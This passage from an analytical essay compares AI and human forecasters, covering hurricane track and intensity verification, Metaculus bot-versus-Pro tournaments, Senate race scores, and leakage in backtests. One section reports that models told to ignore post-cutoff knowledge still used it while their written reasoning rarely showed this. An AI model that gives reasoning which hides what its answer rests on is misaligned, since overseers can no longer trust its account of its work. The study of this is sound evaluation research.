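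Official forecasters have overclaimed too. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that verification over many storms shows the official forecast "surpassing any individual model forecast". That was a fair summary of the years before DeepMind's model arrived. In the centre's comparison for 2023–25, the best single model, the conventional European one, had skill scores about 5% lower than the official forecast's. But that comparison excludes DeepMind's model because it started only in June 2025, and in the 2025 track tables it beat the official forecast at most ranges.

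### The 2026 season

The model's lead on track seems to have grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. DeepMind beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity, it matched the official forecast, and HCCA was better than both.

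Most of the strong storms behind that figure were in the Pacific. The Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, Isaias, formed in October, after Franklin's cut-off. Over the whole season, the Atlantic had 10 named storms and the eastern Pacific had 20, of which 10 became hurricanes (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). In 2025, DeepMind's five-day forecasts were 22% better than the official ones in the eastern Pacific and slightly worse in the Atlantic. The 30% may therefore be weak evidence of how the two would compare on a hurricane heading for Florida.

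Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported in mid-October that DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official track forecast across all storms. That result is also preliminary, because the centre publishes its final verification the following spring.

Conventional models at first predicted that Isaias would head for Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. The storm made landfall there, near Destin. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main conventional models were a day or more late. This comes from an analysis by HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded in June 2026 after leaving the centre. The analysis compares models with each other, so it doesn't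 show that DeepMind's model beat the official forecasters on Isaias. It also covers only one storm, which newspapers picked because the AI did well.

In August, a team from Google published a paper in Nature on the model. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which the company equates to a decade of progress. This was a backtest on storms from 2023 and 2024, and it compared the model with other weather models, not human forecasters. The live results from 2025 agree with it quite well. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's 72-hour error was 66.5 nautical miles, and the conventional European model's 48-hour error was 65.2. The gain over the official forecast at that range was nearer nine hours, so it is a mistake to quote the "extra day" as a lead over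 human forecasters.

Several of the people who evaluate the forecasts have worked on the model. The paper's co-authors include Franklin, Hogsett and two of the four people who wrote the centre's 2025 verification report. This is less of a problem than it would be with a vaguer measure, because a track error is the distance between two points on a map. The centre publishes both the forecasts and the best tracks, so a sceptic can recalculate the errors.

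### Forecasters who use the model they compete with

NHC forecasters can see DeepMind's forecast before they issue their own, along with every other model, satellite images and reports from aircraft. Comparing their forecasts with DeepMind's therefore tests whether forecasters with all this information can improve on the model, not how well they would do without it. In 2025, their track forecasts were mostly less accurate than the model's.

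It is harder to say how the official forecasters would have done without AI. Lowry argues that DeepMind's model probably kept the official forecast from doing badly in 2025. The GFS had a terrible year, with a five-day Atlantic track error of 362 nautical miles, and the official forecast is usually worse when the GFS does poorly. Yet official track errors were below their five-year average. Lowry's explanation is plausible, but the forecasters had other good guidance. The conventional European model's five-day error was 174.5 nautical miles, almost the same as DeepMind's, and Lowry says that forecasters quickly recognised how badly the GFS was doing.

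If seeing the AI's forecasts helped the forecasters, the published gap understates the AI's lead over unaided experts. The centre could measure this by having forecasters record one track before they look at the AI models and another afterwards. Comparing the accuracy of the two tracks would show how much the AI helped the forecasters, and comparing the second track with the AI's own would show how much the forecasters added.

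The AI also depends on human experts. DeepMind trained its model on expert-compiled records of nearly 5,000 past storms and on decades of global weather data. Each forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere produced by the European forecasting centre's conventional system. In 2025, then, a model built on expert records and conventional weather analysis beat experts who were consulting its forecasts.

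The forecasters had reason not to copy DeepMind's model in June 2025. It had no record of live forecasts, and a sensible forecaster gives an untested model modest weight. It turned out to be the best of about a dozen models, but nobody could have known that in advance. They had less reason in 2026, when they had a full season of results and the model was ahead again.

### Accuracy and consistency

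Another defence of the forecasters is that they aren't trying only to minimise average error. A computer model may move a storm's predicted landfall a long way east in one run and back west in the next. Officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours, so NHC forecasters prefer to shift their forecasts gradually until they are sure a change is real. Lowry says the centre knows it gives up some accuracy this way.

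Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, is the main example. Over the whole storm, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast. But in the days before Lowell's closest approach, the model's forecast track jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to issue a warning.

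A consistent forecast can still be wrong, so the centre plots consistency and accuracy together. From 2023 to 2025, its four- and five-day Atlantic forecasts had lower errors than the American, European and British models and HCCA, and changed less from one cycle to the next. That comparison doesn't include DeepMind's model. Its forecasts for Lowell suggest that it changes more between cycles than the official forecast, but one storm isn't enough to tell how much more it usually changes, or whether the forecasters' steadiness is worth a 15% larger error. Developers could also make an AI model steadier by averaging its successive runs, so consistency may not be an advantage unique to people.

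Besides predicting a storm's track and wind speed, official forecasters estimate its size and give probabilities that areas of disturbed weather will develop into cyclones. In 2025 they made 664 of these probability forecasts for the Atlantic, and the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated. The centre's report doesn't compare these forecasts with an AI system's.

### Extreme storms

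AI weather models learn from past weather, which contains few examples of the most extreme events and none of future record-breaking ones. Nath and Palmer (2026), in *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, call for more rigorous testing before public forecasting agencies adopt such models widely.

Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues at the European forecasting centre write in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026) that AI weather models persistently underestimate how strong storms are. In 2025, the centre's own AI model had smaller track errors than NHC's official forecasts across the Atlantic and the Pacific, but its intensity forecasts were no better than the simple baseline. Lowry attributes this to training data too coarse to capture a hurricane's core, and to training that minimises average error, which tends to produce storms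 that weaken too soon.

DeepMind avoided much of this weakness by also training its model on the recorded wind speeds of past hurricanes. The European centre has since added a correction to its AI model that, in a backtest on 2025 storms, cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size. So the weakness, which a score based only on track would not have shown, seems to come from how some AI models are trained, not from AI in general.

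The forecasters' best results came in the hardest cases, those of rapid intensification. A storm intensifies rapidly when its maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which can turn a moderate hurricane into a catastrophic one overnight. The centre scores these forecasts with the critical success index, the ratio that Gilbert calculated for Finley's tornado forecasts before he corrected it for luck. For storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–25, the official forecasts scored higher than the models in both oceans. In the 2025 Atlantic season alone, they also beat DeepMind's model, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*.

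Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 at Category 5, the highest level. The official intensity forecasts were more accurate than every model at nearly every lead time, and forecasters predicted a Category 5 landfall almost three days ahead, when the storm was still Category 1. Google DeepMind also counts Melissa as a success, because its model helped the forecasters predict the rapid strengthening. Lowry agrees that the model gave them the confidence to make such an aggressive forecast. The forecasters could easily have both beaten the model and been helped by it, so Melissa is poor evidence for either side.

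These comparisons select cases by outcome, so they are open to the forecaster's dilemma and could favour anyone who predicted rapid strengthening too often. However, across all Atlantic storms in 2025, the official forecasts for 12 to 72 hours ahead had an average intensity bias within about two knots of zero, and their overall errors were about as small as DeepMind's. Forecasters who predicted rapid strengthening too often could not have achieved this, so the official forecasters' advantage on rapid intensification is probably real, although these comparisons may exaggerate it.

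The same caution applies to sceptics who test AI models on record-breaking weather. Poor results on days that broke heat records, for example, are weak evidence against a model unless it also does badly when all days are scored. The European AI model's intensity forecasts failed that broader test in 2025, and DeepMind's passed it.

A fairer test would fix a threshold in advance, such as Category 5 winds, and score each forecaster's probabilities on every storm. AI models are well suited to this. DeepMind's can now generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm, and if 30 of them reach Category 5, the forecast probability is 3%. Mark DeMaria, a hurricane researcher and another co-author of the Nature paper, has scored probabilities of rapid intensification for the 2025 season in this way. He compared DeepMind's model with other models, not with the official forecasters. DeepMind's 50 scenarios gave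 the best forecasts two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter ranges.

The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest annual total on record, and most years have far fewer. It could take many seasons to find out whether AI or human forecasters are better at predicting them, and the models would probably have changed several times by then.

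## Live tournaments between AI systems and top forecasters

Hurricane forecasters score themselves on a steady supply of similar events, but elections, wars and company announcements don't come in such a series. To compare forecasters on them, researchers have to write the questions, decide how each will be resolved, and collect probabilities before anyone knows the answers.

### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

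IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, ran a large forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It gave competing research teams about 500 questions on world affairs, most of which stayed open for between a month and a year. Every question had written resolution criteria, every probability was dated, and IARPA scored all the teams on the same questions. Forecasters had to enter numerical probabilities instead of phrases like "serious possibility", which had caused Sherman Kent trouble. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

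In experiments, the project also randomly assigned some volunteers to forecast alone and others to online teams whose members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. The teams were more accurate. Random assignment matters because people who choose to join a team may also read more about each question, which could make teams look more helpful than they are. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, calls this the strongest randomized evidence it knows of. That seems fair, even though the company sells team forecasts. But superforecasters joined their elite teams because they were accurate rather than by random assignment, so the experiments are weaker evidence about how much superforecasters gain from working together.

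### How Metaculus runs Pros against bots

Metaculus's contests follow IARPA's rules, with extra controls to stop bots from borrowing human forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later. The contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The ten Pros answered a random third of the questions and had three days for each. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

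This timing may have helped the bots a little, since a Pro who forecast on the first day and never came back would have missed two days of news. The Pros had an advantage too, because they could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. This made them, by Good Judgment's account, closer to a working team than the superforecasters on ForecastBench were.

The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. If all 173 bots had been equally good, each one's average over 99 questions would still have varied by luck, typically by about 3 points. Picking the ten best on the shared questions would then have made the team seem about 6 points better than it really was, which is several times the measured gap between bots and Pros.

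Metaculus also had to close a loophole in numeric questions, where forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, some bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers and none in between. This raised their scores without improving their predictions, and a person drawing a curve on a screen couldn't do it. Metaculus now converts such questions into a format with separate whole-number outcomes.

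### The head-to-head score

To compare the two teams, Metaculus takes the median forecast of each and looks at the probability it gave to what actually happened. The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

The score is the bots' logarithmic score minus the Pros', multiplied by 100. When the Pros forecast 70% and the bots forecast 60%, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or −15, if the event happens. If it doesn't, the score uses the probabilities they gave to that outcome, 30% and 40%, and is 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or +29.

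The example also shows why these contests are so noisy. If the true chance is 70%, the Pros' forecast is exactly right and the bots' is ten percentage points off, yet the Pros gain only about 2 points on average per question like this. On any single question, they gain 15 points if the event happens and lose 29 if it doesn't.

### Six seasons

The averages below score the bots relative to the Pros, so a negative score means that the Pros did better. The last column converts each average into a typical ratio between the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, the bots' probability was typically 18% lower than the Pros', which would be 57% where the Pros said 70%.

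| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

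The interval for summer 2026 is a calculation from the p-value that Wilson reports, 0.935.

The Pros clearly won three of the first four contests. After the fourth, Metaculus saw no clear trend, and those four results suggested the Pros would keep winning comfortably. The gap between the Pros and the bots then almost disappeared. Metaculus held no contest with Pros between mid-2025 and January 2026, so these results can't show whether the bots improved steadily or suddenly.

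The improvement probably comes partly from better models and partly from better software around them. Metaculus enters simple bots that search the news, run one fixed prompt through a language model five times and combine the answers. The best of these placed second of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, when most of the bots ahead of it were more elaborate systems built by hobbyists and startups.

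In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had led in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true of the four contests up to mid-2025, but those results were a year old and the bots in them no longer represented the field. Good Judgment couldn't have known the spring result, because Metaculus published its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), only on 2 September. The spring results are also dated, though less so, because the bots in that contest answered their last question in April.

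### Why a gap near zero is not a tie

The spring 95% interval extends 3.62 points on either side of −1.25. With 99 questions, that is about 1.98 standard errors each way (a standard error is the typical amount by which luck shifts an average), so the standard error is about 1.8 points. Multiplying it by the square root of 99 gives the spread of scores on single questions, which is about 18 points. A gap of 1.25 points is hard to detect when scores vary that much.

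Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a gap that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the Pros really are 1.25 points better, the number of shared questions needed is

((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650.

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for a 95% interval, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed for four contests in five to clear it. With roughly 830 questions, the interval around a measured lead of 1.25 points would just exclude zero. A real lead of that size would be detected only half the time, because luck would push the measured lead below 1.25 the other half. At about 100 questions a contest and three contests a year, 1,650 questions would take more than five years, during which the bots would change many times.

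With 99 questions, the spring contest had only about a 10% chance of detecting a 1.25-point lead by the Pros, so it was very likely to end without a significant difference even if that lead was real. It could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equally good. Its p-value of 0.935 is the chance that equally good teams would show a gap at least that large, not the chance that the teams are equally good. The gap and p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring, so the summer data are compatible with either team being 6 points better.

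If the true gap was the same in both seasons, combining them puts the bots about 1 point behind, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. This is enough to show that the large gaps of 2025 are gone. Claiming that the two sides are equal requires a margin fixed in advance, such as "within 2 points either way", and enough questions for the whole interval to fit inside it. With the spread seen in spring, that would take about 700 questions even if the teams were exactly equal.

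All these figures assume the questions are independent. Metaculus gives less weight to some related bot-only questions for this reason, but it counts every question in the Pro contest equally.

The Pros also beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, a split that lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. But unlike the Pros' 1.25-point lead, the win rate ignores the size of each win, and Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were larger. For example, an event might have a 7% chance of happening when the Pros forecast 5% and the bots forecast 10%. The Pros would win 93% of such questions by about 5 points each and lose the rest by 69, for an average lead of only 0.2 points. Something like this may have happened in spring, since two-thirds of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved No.

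### Individual rankings and team results

In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer, according to Wilson, only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The team scores barely changed between the two seasons, although rankings like these seem to show the Pros well ahead in spring and losing ground fast in summer.

Part of the explanation is that rankings don't show the margins between forecasters. These rankings use the peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did than the average entrant on the same questions. In spring, the ninth-placed Pro averaged 20.57 and the best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.49. With slightly better luck, the bot would have finished behind eight Pros instead of nine.

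Metaculus also ranks by total points, which penalises bots that miss questions. One of Preseen's bots averaged 23.16 points, the fifth-highest average in the table, but ranked 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Ranking by total is sensible, since a high average on fewer questions is more likely to be luck, but it partly measures how reliably a bot submits forecasts instead of how good its judgment is.

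Teamwork probably accounts for most of the rest. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team in spring, whereas teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and adjust their own before Metaculus scored them, so their individual scores include some of this benefit. The individual ranking therefore compares people who could confer with each other to bots that could not.

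Adding bots to a team helps only if they are good. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The individual ranking is more relevant to someone choosing between hiring one Pro and running one bot. The team result is the better guide to what AI can do, because running ten bots costs little more than running one, while hiring ten Pros for three days costs much more than hiring one.

### The Metaculus Cup

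The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone, including bots, has produced most of the headlines about AI overtaking people. In the cup that ended in mid-2025, the best bot came 25th. In the summer 2025 cup, a bot from the startup Mantic came eighth of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten. Mantic's bot came fourth in the autumn cup, and Preseen's came third in spring 2026. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a bot called laertes was in first place on 20 August 2026, during the summer cup, and bots held five of the top ten places.

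The direction is clear and agrees with the Pro contests, but each placing alone is weak evidence. In a press report quoted by the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025), Ben Wilson of Metaculus warned that the summer 2025 cup had only 60 questions and that most contestants were amateurs. Only about 50 of the entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so "eighth of 549" greatly overstates the depth of the field.

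If two equally good forecasters' scores differed from question to question as much as the two teams' did in spring, luck alone would typically put them about 130 points apart over 50 questions. On 20 August, laertes led the forecaster in fifth place by 128 points, 661 to 533. If the cup's points are on a similar scale, the order of the top five is very weak evidence of who was best.

Reporting the best bot each time also creates a selection effect. If the serious contenders are ten bots and ten people of equal skill, a bot will win half the time. The best bot also changes between tournaments, so the finishes of eighth, fourth and third do not belong to a single system. Preseen's third place would be stronger evidence if the same bot did as well in the next few cups.

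Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, called the spring cup a "statistical dead heat" because contests like this always involve so much luck. By November, Alexander was citing the cup, through a September report in The Economist, as evidence that AI equals or beats top humans. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has some reason to talk the results up, calls the results "more like exhibition results". His description seems right for the cup, because bots can compete with the strongest people who enter, but a placing can't establish that they are better. Metaculus (2026) lists the current cup as ending on 1 January 2027, so it has no winner yet.

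### Sixteen Senate races

Supporters of human forecasters also rely on small live contests. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published the day after the US midterm elections of 3 November, compares the superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races on the eve of the election with Polymarket's prices.

One race, in Alaska, was still undecided, so the company gave average Brier scores for both outcomes. The superforecasters scored 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101 if the Democrat, Mary Peltola, won, and 0.108 against 0.130 if she lost. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Associated Press called the race for Peltola on 17 November, so the first pair of scores applies. The superforecasters' score was about 15% lower than the market's, and lower Brier scores are better.

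An average lead of 0.015 over 16 races adds up to 0.24. The post gives both forecasts for five races that Democrats won, and those five are enough to show where the lead came from.

| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' lead in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
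| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

Iowa alone accounts for about 39% of the lead. If Josh Turek, the Democrat there, had narrowly lost, the superforecasters' average lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. A 52% forecast is close to even odds, so being on the right side of 50% is weak evidence of skill.

The five races add up to 0.253, slightly more than the whole lead, so Polymarket was level or a little ahead across the other 11. Alaska was one of the races where Polymarket did better. The scores for the two possible outcomes imply that the superforecasters gave Peltola about 68% and Polymarket gave her about 73%.

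In all five races, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance of winning than the market did, and all five Democrats won. These successes are not independent, because Senate races held on the same day share causes, such as the president's popularity, the state of the economy and any error pollsters make nationwide. Walker (2026), in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Dan Sullivan in Alaska, extending Democratic wave*, describes even the Alaska result as part of a national pattern, and Hanson reports that the Democrats ended up with 56 seats.

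If the wave had gone the other way and Republicans had won those five races, with everything else unchanged, the superforecasters would have lost to Polymarket by about 0.029, nearly twice their actual lead. This kind of correlation between races reduces the effective sample size. By a standard formula, n races with an average correlation of r carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent races. With a correlation of 0.3, a moderate, hypothetical figure, the 16 races carry as much information as about three independent ones.

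The same wave affects other rankings of election forecasters. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that his own model gave the Democrats a 79% chance of a Senate majority, against 76% on Polymarket and about 50% from The Economist. His model did well, but in a year when Democrats won almost everything in doubt, forecasters who leaned towards them would come out ahead whether their reasons were good or bad. Separating skill from a lean would take several elections, including some in which Republicans did better than expected.

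The superforecasters faced a relatively tough baseline, because Good Judgment compared their forecasts with the market's on the last day. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, but improved as election day approached. A week before that comparison, the superforecasters had Kansas at 52% and Polymarket had it at 38%, and the market then moved towards them. However, Good Judgment doesn't explain how it chose the 16 races, and it published the comparison after it knew who had won.

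Like the company's counts of Fed decisions, the comparison leaves out AI systems. Bots were forecasting some of the same races, including Michigan, which Preseen's bot covered, so anyone with the dated forecasts could score all three on the same list of races.

### Questions that resolve within months

Every question in Metaculus's spring contest resolved by the end of May 2026, less than five months after the first one opened. Such short-term questions give results quickly, but they favour forecasters who put extra weight on the status quo. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots tells them that good forecasters do this because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is good for a question about next month but can be bad for one about 2031.

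If a government has a 2% chance of falling each month and a forecaster thinks it is 1%, the forecaster will put its chance of surviving three months at 97% when the right answer is 94%. It would take a great many questions to notice that error. Over five years, the same forecaster's estimate will be 55% when the right answer is 30%. Two forecasters could therefore tie in every Metaculus contest and still disagree widely about the long run. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts a real short-term question, whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of October, with a long-term one, whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030.

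Forecasters with good short-range records have still misjudged AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. AI systems that make forecasts seem to have the same weakness. Alexander notes that, in the summer of 2026, both top humans and top AI systems gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

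This evidence has the same flaw as the Senate comparison, because forecasts about AI progress depend mostly on one trend. AI progressed faster than expected, so forecasters who leaned towards speed look accurate. In the slowest field of technology over the same period, the optimists might have done worst. The evidence does show that accuracy on Metaculus-style questions doesn't automatically carry over to a subject that is changing quickly.

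The other large gap is in conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, such as a recession if a tariff passes. People making decisions usually want this kind of forecast. Alexander reports that about a year before his November article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

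A tournament needs far more questions if they are conditional, because a forecast can't be scored when its condition never happens. If one condition in five came true, detecting a 1.25-point gap would take about 8,250 questions instead of 1,650.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a voter or minister what effect a choice would have. Alexander gives the example of the chance of a bad economy in 2027 if the Democrats won in 2026. That chance could be high because a bad economy helped them win, rather than because their policies do harm. A tournament cannot rerun 2027 with a different winner, so the institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but he sees no obvious reason why the drop in performance from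 ordinary to conditional to causal forecasting should differ between the two.

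## Tests on events that have already happened

Collecting 1,650 questions, enough to reliably detect a small gap between good forecasters, would take more than five years of live contests at Metaculus's pace. Forecasting platforms already hold thousands of resolved questions. In a backtest on these questions, a researcher limits an AI system to information from before a chosen date and can score its answers the same day, so developers can quickly learn whether a change to a prompt helped.

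The weakness of backtests is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the system during the test. Even a little leakage can determine the result of a close comparison.

### How outcomes leak

A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff" for each model to warn users that it may not know about later events, but the cutoff doesn't guarantee that it knows nothing about them. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. It is safest to assume that a model may know about anything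 that happened before its release.

Search engines are a second source of leakage, because AI forecasters need them to find news and their date filters are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Publishers often update a page without changing its date, and sidebars and price widgets show current information on old articles.

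Search results can reveal later events even when the pages themselves haven't been edited, because search engines rank old pages using what people have found interesting since. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Deleting pages that contain later news doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an article first reported that a merger was close and later added that it had collapsed. The original version would have misled a forecaster at the time, so deleting the article helps the AI system avoid a mistake that people made.

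The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test made up of resolved questions, the answer must be no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another dataset. Testers can avoid this by keeping only questions for which either answer could be known by the date of the test.

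Researchers who write questions from news reports after the event create a different clue to the answer. One such dataset asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think of that question unless a body had been found there. The dataset also includes altered versions with the opposite answer, but simple classifiers could still get over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting patterns in the questions.

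### Telling a model to forget

The newest models can be fairly tested on the fewest past events, because they have trained on the most recent news. Some researchers have tried to get around this by telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. About 200 resolved before all of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest resolved after all of them.

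The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, barely better than answering 50% every time. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two sets, so the later questions weren't much harder. Telling the models to use only what was known before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap between earlier and later questions. The instruction worked best on business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst on geopolitics, closing 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to ignore what they know about heavily reported events such as elections.

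A comparison of two models supports the view that knowledge of outcomes caused the gap. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on events that neither model's training data covered.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect whether it used knowledge of later events. Some leaks are obvious. One Gemini model that was supposed to be ignorant of 2023 was asked whether any country would join NATO that year. It listed the members that had ratified and gave a probability of 100%. But about 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, and the models still did better on the earlier questions. Models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references, yet had a larger performance gap than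 the others (0.086 against 0.064). A backtest that relies on telling a model to ignore what it knows is therefore very weak evidence of forecasting skill.

### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, which used GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons an event might or might not happen, and estimate its probability. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, reported that it got 87.7% of 177 resolved Metaculus questions right, against 87.0% for the site's crowd of forecasters, a difference of about one question. They called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, and crowds usually forecast better than individuals.

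The Brier scores in the accompanying technical report show how narrow the result was.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Bot, before recalibration | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| Bot, after recalibration | 0.0934 |

Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, and the recalibration method, Platt scaling, corrects for this by moving them further away. In its simplest form, it raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 1.73, for example, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 92% (about 11 to 1). Recalibration changed the bot's error from 5% larger than the crowd's to 2% smaller. It is a legitimate part of a forecasting system, but the crowd's forecasts weren't recalibrated.

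Danny Halawi, who had led the study behind the 2024 dataset mentioned above, ran the bot's code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023. According to a comment quoting him under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a post about the bot on the forum LessWrong, the bot's error was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, which makes the bot's 38% larger. The crowd is the fair comparison because the questions differed from the original 177. Halawi also found that GPT-4o knew who had become speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, and the Metaculus data included a question about this. His replication was informal, and one commenter wanted someone else to check it before trusting it.

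Another commenter tested the date filter on a question from the announcement, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. With results restricted to before October 2023, the first article Google returned had a 2022 publication date but contained updates from April 2024.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* objected to the leakage and the one-sided recalibration. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, and acknowledged that a simple bot this good would make much of its work obsolete. It also found problems in three similar papers. One claimed, after a test on only 31 questions, that a group of language models was as accurate as a human crowd. That paper counted two groups as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent.

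FutureSearch withdrew one criticism after readers pointed out that it had misread how the bot's results were averaged. Phan and colleagues, who created the bot, wrote that by "superhuman" they meant roughly the accuracy of a crowd, not superiority in every respect. They also said in online discussions that they had screened for leakage more carefully than critics assumed, and Paleka and colleagues confirm that the bot's creators filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. Neither defence explains Halawi's result. A live test would have avoided the dispute over leakage, and a member of the Metaculus team offered to cover the bot's running costs if its creators entered it in the Metaculus tournament.

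### The AIA Forecaster

The hedge fund Bridgewater's AI laboratory was more careful a year later. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents research each question separately. A supervisor agent then looks up the facts they disagree on, and Platt scaling adjusts the result. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster. Equally good forecasters would show a gap that large by chance about 15% of the time, so the test doesn't show which was better.

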